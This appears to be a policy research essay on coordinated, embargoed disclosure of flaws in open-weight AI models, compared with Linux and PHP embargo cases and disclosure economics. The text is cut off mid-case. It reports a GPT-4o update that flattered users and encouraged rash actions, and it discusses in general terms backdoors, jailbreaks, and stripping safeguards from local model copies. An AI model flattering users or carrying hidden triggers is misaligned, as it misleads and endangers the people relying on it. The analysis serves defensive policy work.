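# Can Coordinated, Embargoed Fixes Work for Open-Weight AI Models?

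## How embargoed fixes work in open-source software, and what differs for model weights

Coordinated disclosure means telling the people who can fix a security flaw about it before telling the public. Whoever finds the flaw reports it privately, and the software's maintainers write a fix. Everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret until an agreed date, when the flaw and the fix are published together. This period of secrecy is called an embargo.

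Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight AI model. The model's flaws can include jailbreaks (prompts that get past its safeguards), backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training), knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, and bad advice in ordinary use. Whether an embargo can help with these flaws depends mostly on its last step, when somebody has to put the fix in place. That step works reasonably well in software.

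### One flaw from report to reboot

The Linux kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. Most people get it from a distribution, such as Debian, Red Hat or Ubuntu, rather than directly from its developers. The distribution packages the kernel with other software and sends out updates, so most users receive a kernel fix only after their distribution releases it.

StackRot, a 2023 flaw in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user of a machine gain greater control over it, was handled this way. On 15 June, Ruihan Li, who found the flaw, reported it to the kernel's security team and to linux-distros, a private mailing list for the distributions' security staff. Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, led the repair. The flaw was complicated, and the developers needed nearly two weeks to agree on patches. On 28 June, Torvalds merged the fix into the main kernel source, which anyone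 can read, without advertising it as a security fix. By 1 July, the developers had added it to three stable versions of the kernel. Li announced the flaw on 5 July and promised to release the full exploit code by the end of the month.

That was six days later than the list's rules allowed. The person who runs the list under the name Solar Designer explained the exception publicly in *StackRot (CVE-2023-3269)* (2023), writing that the extra days gave distributions time to prepare updates and testers time to catch mistakes in the fix. The fix did have mistakes, which caused trouble on three less common processor types and made a new warning message appear far too often. Afterwards, Solar Designer was still not sure the delay had been worth it.

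The last step, installing the fix, is up to users, and a more recent flaw illustrates this better. In July 2026 the security firm Qualys, working with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, found a kernel flaw that could give any local user full control of a machine. Qualys' *RefluXFS* (2026) estimates that more than 16.4 million systems were at risk. Qualys told linux-distros on 15 July and published on 22 July, within an hour of the agreed time. Fixed kernels were available by then, but Qualys knew of no reliable workaround, so each machine stayed vulnerable until its administrator installed the new kernel and restarted.

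A patch channel is a route by which a maintainer's fix reaches copies already in use. Here it runs from the maintainers' source code through a distribution's servers to that restart. The administrator doesn't have to use the channel, but it exists before anyone finds the flaw, and the administrator has a good reason to use it because their own machine is at risk.

### The rules of the linux-distros list

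Openwall, a security project, hosts the linux-distros mailing list. According to Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, twenty distributions were members in August 2026, including Debian, Red Hat, SUSE, Ubuntu and the Linux teams of Amazon and Microsoft. Anyone may report a flaw to the list if they accept its terms.

The reporter must propose a publication date at the start. Openwall accepts embargoes of up to 14 days from the first message to the list, but prefers fewer than seven. An embargo of less than a day is usually not useful. The limit has barely changed in fourteen years. *distros & linux-distros embargo period and message format* (Solar Designer, 2012) extended it to 19 days for reports that arrived on a Thursday or Friday, so that publication could fall early in a week. The current rules no longer include that extension.

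When the embargo ends, the reporter must post to a public list, oss-security, with enough detail for distributions outside the private list to fix the flaw. A reporter who has shared exploit code with the private list may leave it out of this post, but Openwall encourages publishing it within 1 to 30 days.

Members may share what they learn only with colleagues who need it to prepare the fix. They may not give customers the fix early, even without explaining what it is for. A member who leaks information must tell the reporter and the list at once, and then investigate how the leak happened.

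The entry conditions matter most for AI models. They limit early access to those who can act on it quickly. A distribution must have users outside its own organisation and a public record, at least a year long, of releasing fixes within 10 days of a flaw becoming public. Openwall's reasoning is that a week's head start does little good for users of a distribution that is slow to fix flaws. Reporters are similarly advised to consider, before posting, what members could reasonably do about the flaw during the embargo.

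In practice, most embargoes are short. Openwall logged 139 embargoed reports between January and October 2026, with a median embargo of 6.7 days and an average of 8.6. By the dates in that log, nine lasted more than 15 days, though two of those flaws had already appeared in public elsewhere. The longest embargo, almost 58 days, was for a report labelled "AI slop" in the eventual public posting.

### The dispute with the kernel developers

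Once maintainers put the fix for an embargoed flaw in a public open-source repository, anyone can read the code and work out what was wrong. Openwall's general rule is that a public fix makes the flaw public, so the reporter must post the details straight away.

Linux kernel developers have a different custom. They post a fix publicly without mentioning security, merge it, and leave any explanation for later, though they don't require one. Greg KH (2022), writing on behalf of the kernel's security team in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel*, confirmed that the reporter decides whether to disclose anything after the fix is merged.

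The two customs collided in February 2022. A kernel maintainer had sent a reporter to linux-distros even though the reporter had openly refused the list's terms, on the expectation that members would not really enforce them. That May, Solar Designer took the problem to the public list. Liguori (2022), in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel*, answered with a description of what a kernel embargo permits:

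- Developers discuss the patch on a public mailing list.
- A maintainer merges it into a public source tree.
- Torvalds and the stable maintainers may merge it too.
- Distributions may ship the result as a routine update.

Only the patch's security significance stays secret. In Liguori's experience, outsiders spotted and announced it surprisingly rarely, and he thought the list should accept the arrangement.

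Jason A. Donenfeld, another participant, thought this missed the point. Attackers read commit logs, the public record of changes to the code, so they can learn of a flaw as soon as the patch is public. After that, the embargo delays only the official announcement, and on this view the delay mainly keeps defenders uninformed.

Donenfeld lost the vote. In *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel*, Solar Designer (2022) counted about four and a half votes for relaxing the rule and one for keeping it, and on 24 May 2022 added an exception for flaws that the kernel's security team is handling or has just handled. This exception let the StackRot fix sit in public code for a week. A later case supports Donenfeld's argument, though. In May 2026, according to TechRadar's *Another major Linux security flaw revealed*, someone built an exploit from a public kernel commit shortly after the patch appeared,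 and an embargo that should have lasted until 20 May ended within hours.

StackRot led to a second dispute, this time over how to count the embargo period. Solar Designer (2023) explained in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again* that the kernel team usually counts up to seven days from when a fix is ready, while the linux-distros list counts 14 days from when the flaw is reported to it, whether or not a fix exists. Torvalds also objected to the rule that reporters who share exploits with the list must later publish them. The kernel team changed its documentation to warn reporters never to contact linux-distros before discussing it with the team. Solar Designer approved of the change, having no better solution ready. Writing that August, after the change, Solar Designer was open to relaxing the rule on exploits but saw a reason to keep it: unpublished exploits in members' mailboxes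 make those mailboxes worth attacking, and if someone does break in, only the attackers benefit.

The dispute has since eased, and the two sets of rules are now fairly compatible. Under the kernel's current policy, set out in the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, the team may withhold a finished fix for seven days, or exceptionally 14, and reporters should not contact linux-distros until the maintainers have accepted a fix. Openwall asks for the same order, so the list's embargo period starts when the distributions have a fix to ship.

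A two-week embargo is too short for some flaws. Those in processor designs can take from three months to more than a year to become public, and the kernel team handles them on a separate encrypted list. Solar Designer was glad that almost none of them had come to linux-distros. Processor flaws are probably a closer precedent for AI models than StackRot is, because in both cases repairs are slow and involve several companies.

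AI is now straining the short embargoes too. The kernel team tells reporters to treat any bug they found with AI as already public, because several researchers tend to find the same bug at the same time. By that standard, RefluXFS would have gone straight to a public list. Stanley, who coordinates disclosure for the cloud software project OpenStack, described its processes in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) as "bursting at the seams" under the number of reports.

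### What weights are, and why a copy has no patch channel

The weights of a language model are a very long list of numbers in a file, with values set by training. To run the model, a computer turns the user's text into numbers and combines them with the weights to calculate what text should come next. Everything the model can do is stored somewhere in the weights, but no particular line of the file holds a particular behaviour. RefluXFS was caused by one check in the kernel that relied on an out-of-date address. A developer can find and correct such a check without changing the rest of the kernel. When a model gives dangerous answers to a certain kind of prompt, there is usually no equivalent place to look.

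Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, argue that the analogy with open-source software fails here. People write code so that other people can read and edit it, and turning it into a working program is cheap. With a model, the developer who learns of a flaw has three main options, none of them good:

- **Light retraining.** The developer can adjust the existing weights so that the model refuses a request or loses some knowledge. Zingg and colleagues judge these methods not robust.
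- **Filters.** A separate program can check what goes into the model and what comes out. This works only where somebody chooses to run the filter.
- **Full retraining.** This is the likeliest to give a robust fix, and it takes a great deal of computing power.

Zingg and colleagues add that their judgement rests on today's tools and may need revision.

The lack of a readable link between weights and behaviour also makes a fix harder for recipients to check. Members of linux-distros review one another's patches during an embargo, with Ubuntu leading the review, and they can read the changed lines. A company that received corrected weights under embargo could only test them, and would have to trust the developer that the new weights fixed the flaw without adding another. If a lasting fix requires full retraining, an embargo that starts with the first report will also expire long before the fix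 is ready.

Even if the developer produces a good fix, it still has to reach the copies people have downloaded. A downloaded weight file works indefinitely without any connection to the developer. The developer of a closed model, which runs only on servers that the developer or its contractors control, can change it for every user at once. Developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt an update, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and nobody can roll back all existing copies. Developers generally cannot see the copies either. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists among the main risks of open release that the developer can no longer observe how people use the model or trace misuse to its source.

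Like the developers of open-weight models, Torvalds cannot force anyone to install an update and does not know who runs his software, so the difference between Linux and open-weight models is smaller than people sometimes suggest. But most Linux users get the kernel through distributions, which already have update systems and a record of using them. Some holders of open-weight models have a company as a similar intermediary, but many have none.

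A model developer can always publish a successor, but switching to one can disrupt users more than installing a patch. A kernel patch changes a few lines, and administrators can expect everything else to go on working. A successor is a new set of weights, which may write differently, do better at some tasks and worse at others, or need different hardware. Anyone who has trained the old model further on their own data has to do that work again. The successor gives users a reason to switch, but the old file still runs for those who keep it. Replacing the file on a download site does help with people who have not downloaded the model yet.

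### Two OpenAI models

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model that people used through ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On 28 April OpenAI began to restore an earlier version. Users did not have to do anything, and they could not have kept the flawed version. OpenAI did not have to understand the flaw before removing it. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch, so changes of this kind were routine.

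That August, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, one of its first two open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b from the hosting site Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI could not reverse the release. If it had stopped offering the file, the model would have been harder to get, but existing copies would have remained.

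The comparison is a little unfair because it concerns what OpenAI could have done, and no known flaw in gpt-oss-120b had made the company want to recall it. Still, the stakes were not trivial, because in OpenAI's tests before release, the model came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's frontier closed model on practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons.

### Three situations

A coordinated fix has very different prospects depending on when someone finds the flaw and who is running the model by then.

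Before the weights are public, the developer holds the only copies or shares them with a few testers. It can retrain the model, remove material from the training data, postpone the release or cancel it. A tester who reports a flaw privately does much what Li did with StackRot, except that no users are exposed while the developer works. Release is irreversible, so what the developer does beforehand matters more, which is a central point of *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Staged release, which widens access in steps, lets the developer keep these options for longer.

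After an open-weight model is released, many people use it through hosted providers, which run it on their own servers and sell access. These providers are the closest AI equivalent to Linux distributions. They can replace the weights or add a filter, and their customers get the change without doing anything. A private list of hosted providers could work much as linux-distros does, provided its members can act within the embargo.

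After a model's weights are released, people can run local copies that only they can update. The developer can announce a flaw and offer new weights, but each holder decides whether to install them.

A single flaw can be in the last two situations at once, and for a popular model it normally will be. Providers might have a fix running on the agreed date, while every local copy still has the flaw and its description is now public.

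### Who wants the fix

Whether a local copy gets fixed depends on what its holder wants. A willing user would install a fix on hearing of it, if doing so weren't too burdensome, but a malicious user wouldn't, because the fix would prevent what they want the model for.

This distinction hardly matters in ordinary software. An attacker who leaves their own kernel unpatched endangers only their own machine, and victims are protected by patching theirs. But an open-weight model can itself be the attacker's tool, so the person whose copy most needs a fix may be the least inclined to install it. Zingg and colleagues separate the malicious user from three other adversaries: an outsider who poisons the training data or distributes a doctored copy, an insider at the developer, and a dishonest developer. The model's user is a possible victim of those three and wants help.

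Backdoors are the most promising kind of flaw for a coordinated fix because the trigger works against anyone who relies on the model. A hospital and a criminal gang would both want it removed from their own copies. Unsafe behaviour in ordinary use is nearly as promising, since a firm whose model invents medical doses or encourages distressed customers to act rashly will want the correction. Sycophancy is a less clear case because some users may prefer a model that flatters them.

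Among users willing to install fixes, some have more reason than others to want jailbreaks blocked. A company that offers a model to the public wants to block them because its own customers may try them. Someone who runs the model alone at home has little to gain from the fix. A malicious user would like the jailbreak to keep working but does not really need it with a local copy, because filters are trivial to switch off and further training can remove refusals from the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already produced thousands of open-weight text models with their safeguards disabled in this way.

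Dangerous capabilities are the hardest problem to fix because malicious users want to keep them and well-meaning users may too. The knowledge that lets a model break into a network is closely tied to the knowledge that lets it defend one, so a security team that installed the fix might find its model worse at defense. The people who would gain most from removing the capability are the possible victims of an attack, who generally have no copy of the model to update.

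## What theory says an embargo gains when some copies are never updated

During an embargo, most people who run the flawed software do not know that anything is wrong with it. Supporters of embargoes accept this because they believe three things:

- Defenders can use the secret period to prepare a fix.
- The fix will reach most copies once it is public.
- Attackers are unlikely to learn of the flaw before then.

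*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), a game-theoretic study of how to release AI models, adds a condition. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so installing the fix has to take less time than working out an attack from it.

### How the premises hold up for weights

Software makers can use a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better than earlier ones at finding software flaws, through Project Glasswing. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared these firms mainly with Chinese technology firms, which could not get the model. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from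 1.4% before the launch. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic chose the firms and China has different disclosure rules. Mosk also could not observe whether users installed the fixes.

The developer of an open-weight model can do less with a ten-day embargo, since full retraining will usually take longer. Other developers might also need the time, because some jailbreaks work on many models. But they may never hear of the flaw. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that organisations receiving AI flaw reports do not pass them on by default.

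The premise that the fix will reach most copies is harder to support. Landolt and colleagues assume in their model that a patch spreads steadily and reaches every machine nine weeks after release, based on a software-sector average of 63 days. No such timeline applies to a local copy whose holder never hears of the fix. Zingg and colleagues point out that software vendors can also show intrusive warnings or stop a program from running until the user updates it. A developer can do neither with a downloaded weight file. Companies that have built products on an open-weight model also inherit its flaws, and their customers are protected only once those companies apply the fix.

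Even the updates that people install may not help. Zingg and colleagues note that in ordinary software, each person who patches leaves attackers with one fewer target. But when well-meaning users block a bioweapons jailbreak in their own copies of the model, the possible victims are no safer.

Even for software, it is disputed whether attackers usually learn of a flaw first. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, cites measurements from two security firms. Mandiant reports that the average time to exploit has turned negative, meaning attackers tend to strike before the fix is out. VulnCheck finds no change in the share of flaws exploited by the day of disclosure. *SoK* also cites working exploits derived from public fixes within hours, though this evidence comes from one lab and one open-weight model.

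For flaws in weights, the benefit of an embargo depends on the kind of flaw. If someone planted a backdoor, at least one attacker has known about it from the start, and an embargo can only keep others from finding out. If the flaw is a jailbreak, an attacker who has a local copy hardly needs to know about it. Secrecy does more to protect hosted copies, and possibly other models, since attacks developed on open weights sometimes work on unrelated models too.

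### Shevlane and Dafoe on borrowing from software

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest versions of GPT-2, a text generator, and called its step-by-step release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The phrase comes from computer security, and much of the criticism also came from that field. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to show that holding it back was futile. One of them objected that software embargoes often last about a month, while OpenAI's delay lasted several months.

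Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that both sides were borrowing conclusions from a field with unusually favourable conditions. They proposed asking how much a disclosure helps attackers and defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have found the knowledge anyway or cannot apply it. The attackers who gain most are able to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Defenders gain if they were unaware of the problem, if the disclosure prompts more people to work on a solution, and if a solution exists that is easy to spread.

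Software flaws do well on this test. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Flaws are also fairly easy to find, so attackers might well have found a given flaw without help. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software flaws with a weakness in master-key systems that a researcher published in 2003. Anyone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks in each building.

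Local copies of a model fall between the two. Sending out new weights is much cheaper than changing locks, but someone still has to install them at every site.

Shevlane and Dafoe argued on different grounds against assuming that openness helps defenders in AI. Many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. Criminals had already used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive, and society cannot easily patch the habit of recognising people by voice. Software that detects synthetic speech might help, but using it could mean monitoring calls and flagging innocent ones. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do net harm to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

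Grover's developers defended publication by arguing that malicious actors could easily build their own models for generating fake news, and that studying the threat was the way to prepare for it. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that some states could build such models, but note that most people who might misuse the research have less talent and computing power than a state. They also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, and argue that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

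This argument is about publishing research, and it does not directly apply to a flaw in a model that is already public. An appendix on accidental harms is closer to this case, because it covers defects in the technology itself, which researchers can repair before or after publication. For open weights, only a repair before publication reaches every copy. The framework also leaves out the benefits of openness unrelated to security, so a poor score on it is not by itself a reason to keep a model closed.

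### What economists say about deadlines

Economists have mostly treated disclosure as a question of timing. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled a coordinator who acts in the public interest and decides how long a software vendor may keep a flaw secret while it works on a patch. Working quickly costs the vendor more, so it prefers to take longer, but the chance that attackers find the flaw grows as it does. The best policy in the model is a deadline between immediate disclosure and permanent secrecy, and shorter than the vendor would like. In practice, 90 days with a possible 30-day extension became the norm for vendors.

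Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, reports that this result held when Arora and co-authors added users who do not install the patch. Some deadline is still best in that case, but it may achieve less for open-weight models. A deadline works by putting pressure on the vendor, and most of the delay in updating local copies comes from their holders, who are under no such pressure.

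Disclosure does seem to put pressure on vendors. In a separate empirical study, Arora and colleagues found that immediate disclosure made vendors more likely to release a patch and quicker to do so, but also led to more attacks.

In a model by Cavusoglu and co-authors, which Ozment also summarises, the best deadline depends on the difficulty of the patch, the risk and the users. When a flaw affects several vendors, no deadline can guarantee that all of them will patch. This suggests that a deadline may not get every developer to fix a jailbreak that works on many AI models.

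Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2019) adds users who weigh the protection an update offers against the trouble of installing it, and a hacker who can spend resources searching for unknown flaws. Disclosure can be the best policy only if searching takes few resources. Otherwise, disclosure reveals a flaw the hacker might not have looked for. According to Landolt and colleagues, Canann's result also requires enough users to install the patch. AI is reducing the resources needed to search, which makes the first condition easier to meet than it was, but the requirement that enough users install the patch is likely to fail for local copies.

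Landolt and colleagues respond to cheap searching by moving the head start earlier, so that defenders get a new AI model before attackers do. In their model, the attack frequency is 0.34 when both sides get Mythos Preview at once. It falls to about 0.27 when defenders get it first and attackers still have the previous model, and the best head start is around 168 days. These numbers are uncertain because five AI-generated "experts" estimated how often each side would succeed, and the cost of delaying a release could not be grounded in public data. The finding that a head start reduces attacks is more believable than the 168-day figure.

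### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A model has 1,000 copies in use, and a fix takes 10 days to make. One copy-day is one copy that stays flawed for one day after the flaw becomes public. Once the fix is out, the number of flawed copies halves every *h* days, so if *N* copies are flawed at that point, the total exposure from then on is *N* × *h* / ln 2 copy-days, or about 1.44 × *N* × *h*.

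Suppose first that every copy has a working patch channel and the half-life is 10 days. Exposure after the fix is about 14,400 copy-days. Immediate disclosure adds 10,000 copy-days, because all 1,000 copies are exposed for the 10 days before a fix exists.

Now suppose that hosted providers run 600 of the copies and install the fix the day it is ready. Individual holders run the other 400 and replace half of the remaining copies every 180 days. Exposure after the fix is about 103,900 copy-days, nearly all of it in the first couple of years. Immediate disclosure again adds 10,000 copy-days.

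| | Immediate disclosure | 10-day embargo | Saved by the embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| All copies update, half-life 10 days | 24,400 | 14,400 | 10,000 (41%) |
| 600 hosted, 400 local with half-life 180 days | 113,900 | 103,900 | 10,000 (9%) |

The embargo saves the same amount both times because it only removes exposure from the days before the fix exists. The percentage falls because so much exposure comes after that. Saving 10,000 copy-days is still worthwhile if ten days of secrecy has few drawbacks, but other measures could easily matter more. For example, cutting the half-life of the local copies from 180 days to 160 would save about 11,500 copy-days, more than the whole embargo.

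Some holders will probably never update. If the holders of 100 local copies keep the old weights, those copies add 36,500 copy-days a year for as long as people run them.

Counting copies this way makes sense for a backdoor, but much less for a jailbreak or a dangerous capability, because the copies that matter then belong to people who want to misuse them. The embargo still means these people learn of the flaw ten days later, unless they find it on their own.

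### If the secret gets out

Suppose there is a 2% chance each day that someone leaks the flaw publicly. A 10-day embargo then has an 18% chance of leaking. Some leaks would come late in the embargo, so the flaw stays secret for about 9 of the 10 days on average. The embargo therefore saves about 9,100 copy-days instead of 10,000.

Secrecy is more valuable but harder to keep when a fix is slow. If the fix requires full retraining and takes 90 days, a perfect embargo would save 90,000 copy-days. But at the same daily risk of a leak, the embargo has an 84% chance of leaking, which reduces the expected saving to about 41,500 copy-days.

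A leak that reaches only attackers is worse than a public one, because holders get no warning. With the same 10-day fix, suppose a public warning would have led the holders of 200 local copies to stop using the model until the fix arrived. Immediate disclosure would then lead to 8,000 copy-days of exposure before the fix, compared with the full 10,000 under an embargo that attackers knew about from the first day. The embargo would still do better on average unless the chance of such a leak was above 80%. This calculation leaves out damage to trust, which could be considerable if holders later learned that attackers had known all along.

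### Never publishing the details

Some flaws might be better left unannounced. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, made this case for ordinary software. Someone who finds a flaw and tells nobody causes no attacks. Harm follows only if an attacker finds the same flaw, exploits it privately for a while, and the flaw then becomes public anyway. Disclosure therefore reduces the expected harm only if

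*p* × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub

where *p* is the chance of rediscovery, *C*priv is the harm from private exploitation and *C*pub is the harm after publication. Rescorla assumed that every rediscovery is by an attacker, which favours disclosure, and still found little evidence that disclosure was worthwhile.

Slow patching was a large part of the reason. Rescorla noted that wider use of automatic updates would reduce *C*pub and make disclosure look better. But local copies of a model raise *C*pub, which strengthens the case against disclosure.

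The worked example shows the size of the difference. In the software case, we assume that silence means no fix ships until attackers are caught using the flaw. In the open-weight case, we assume that the hosted providers quietly install the fix and only the 400 local copies remain exposed. The table starts with 30 days of private exploitation because Rescorla cites an estimate of about a month between an attacker's discovery of a flaw and its publication.

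| | Silence beats an embargo if the chance of rediscovery is below | Silence beats immediate disclosure if it is below |
|---|---|---|
| All copies update, 30 days of private exploitation | 32% | 55% |
| 400 local copies, 30 days of private exploitation | 90% | 98% |
| 400 local copies, one year of private exploitation | 42% | 46% |

The last row matters because Rescorla expected administrators to notice attacks on their machines, whereas there may be nobody able to notice when someone misuses a local copy in private. A year is therefore not a pessimistic guess.

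RAND, a research organisation, estimated that about 5.7% of secret software flaws are rediscovered each year, according to a press release quoted by the security firm Flashpoint. Over three years this adds up to about 16%, low enough that staying silent is the best choice in every row. The chance of rediscovery within a 10-day embargo would be under 0.2%. A rate this low makes an embargo safe, but it also makes publishing at all hard to justify. An embargo is the best choice mainly for flaws that attackers would probably find within a few years but not within a few days.

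Critics, including Cramer (2004) on the Bugtraq security mailing list, thought Rescorla had underestimated how often bugs are rediscovered. Thor Lancelot Simon, on another list, reported from experience that different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla agreed that the question "hasn't received enough study". Ozment then found that people often rediscovered flaws in Microsoft products within a fairly short time, but the Belfer Center's *Taking Stock* (2017) still reported little academic work on the subject. All of these estimates predate AI tools that find bugs, and they concern software rather than model weights.

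Rescorla had a second argument that does not depend on a low rate. Even if attackers will eventually find every flaw, most people would rather suffer the harm later than now. At annual discount rates of 3% to 12%, and with flaws found as slowly as the data suggested, discovery by attackers would have to be 12% to 52% more harmful than ordinary disclosure to justify publishing. This argument may be stronger for models, which people tend to abandon as better ones appear. A flaw that attackers find three years from now might affect few copies still in use.

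Silence is a poor policy for a planted backdoor. Rescorla's calculation assumes that no attacker knows of the flaw yet, and he accepted that the balance changes once someone is exploiting it, because disclosure then brings an immediate benefit. Whoever planted the backdoor can use it against every local copy until the holders learn that they should stop trusting the model. Silence also removes the pressure on developers that Arora and colleagues measured, and a developer embarrassed by a flaw has its own reasons to stay silent.

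A developer could instead publish new weights, urge everyone to switch, and not disclose the flaw, much as kernel developers do with security patches. Attackers could not identify the flaw from the changed weights as they can from a few changed lines of code, but they could run the same prompts through both versions and compare the outputs. However, holders would have to do the work of switching models without knowing what they were protecting themselves from.

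## The PHP embargo of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers of roughly 70% of websites. In 2026 its developers kept two serious flaws secret for ten weeks while they prepared a fix, but the secret got out about two days before they planned to publish. The case is a good test of the theory because several people involved published dated accounts, and security firms were recording attack traffic when the news broke.

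Both flaws let an attacker run commands on someone else's server, and together they became known as PHP2Shell. The main inside account is *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) by The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays several of PHP's developers.

### The flaws

PHP gives each web request a memory limit, normally 128 megabytes. Before the fix, when a request hit the limit, PHP stopped what it was doing and jumped to its error handling. If PHP was halfway through building something in memory, the half-built piece stayed there, and PHP later used it as though it were complete. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) explained that an attacker only had to choose when the memory ran out. One way was to send a form with a huge number of headers, which take up more room inside PHP than on the network.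 On the Apache web server with default settings, this worked without a password and before any of the website's own code had run.

The second flaw was similar. An error at the wrong moment could leave PHP pointing at memory from an earlier request, which a later request would then use.

Nearly every request passes through these parts of PHP, so a careless fix could have broken a great many websites.

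### An early sign in 2024

In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab spent two months on PHP's first outside security audit in years. The budget covered only the most critical parts of the code, according to The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). While fixing one of Quarkslab's findings, a developer working for the Foundation noticed the memory problem. The security team thought an attack might be possible but found no concrete way to carry one out, and other bugs had clearer consequences.

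The team developed several possible fixes, but each would have broken existing software, given attackers a new way to crash servers, or required changes to many extensions that other people maintain. The members worked by consensus and could not agree on one, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation has since called the delay "a structural failure", and the team has begun moving to majority decisions. The Foundation mentions no outside researcher waiting to publish, so the team seems to have had no deadline of the kind Arora, Telang and Xu recommend.

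That changed on 11 August 2026, when a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack with the same root cause as the 2024 problem. Calif had been auditing PHP since 30 July under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) explains that the programme gives open-source projects access to OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity models. OpenAI separately reported the same root cause on 11 August. The two reports may not have been entirely independent, since Calif was working through OpenAI's programme and both teams may have used similar models. But the security company Wiz reported another route to the flaw on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more on 18 September.

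### Ten weeks of secrecy

From 11 August, the fix was the top priority for everyone at the Foundation who worked on security. According to Daubois's timeline, the developers still needed until 25 September to propose a fix and until 18 October to finish the final version, four days before the planned publication on Thursday 22 October.

The fix touched 390 files because many parts of PHP relied on the old way of handling memory errors. PHP now lets a request exceed the memory limit, records the error, and stops the request at the next safe point. A second, higher limit ends the process outright. This was a much bigger job than correcting one bad check, and the team probably could not have finished it within the 14 days that linux-distros allows.

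Meanwhile, Linux distributions, web hosts and other vendors were preparing their own versions. Nils Adermann, a member of the Foundation's board, put the number of vendors at close to 100, as quoted in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026). The aim was to get fixes to the companies with the most servers before the public release, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026).

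A group this large is hard to keep quiet. If each of 100 vendors independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking the secret, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is about 39%.

### How word got out

Around 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' two CVE numbers began to spread online. A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue, and a project can reserve one before it publishes any description. According to GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), the PHP project had reserved these two on 12 October.

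The first public mention seems to have been a post on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026) traces it to the user petecooper, who cited a "reliable source" for an announcement of two PHP flaws on 22 October. The post soon came down, but screenshots had already reached X and Mastodon.

Petecooper later apologised. According to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, they had wanted to warn others who follow PHP's four-week release cycle that this release was urgent. Their contact had told them there was no embargo, apparently because somebody further up the chain had passed on the news without mentioning it. An embargo binds only the people who know about it, so petecooper had no reason to keep quiet.

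There were other leaks that day. Calif published a video of its exploit working against several targets. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) summarises a statement from the Foundation, which says Calif published the video by mistake. Calif deleted it, but copies circulated, and the Foundation believes they helped other people develop exploits. The security firm watchTowr, which had known of the embargo, then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. Daubois blames "several people who chose not to wait", which seems unfair to petecooper and perhaps to Calif.

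The leaked information alarmed administrators more than it helped them. Daubois found that the rumours were right about how serious the flaws were but wrong about most of the details. The most repeated advice was to switch off a setting for tracking uploads, but this helped only with the second flaw. For the main flaw, the official advisory's first recommendation was to remove PHP's memory limit, so that an attacker could no longer choose when memory ran out. This counterintuitive step appeared in none of the write-ups that Daubois read.

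The PHP team brought the release forward by about a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. It could not publish immediately because vendors were still packaging the fix. For about 23 hours, anyone could know that PHP had two critical flaws, but there was no official fix to install. Taking a website offline was the safest option left, and Greig reports that companies and governments did this with hundreds of sites on the day of the release.

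### Chainguard's early release

Chainguard, a security company that distributes ready-built software, published builds of PHP containing the fix at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before the new time.

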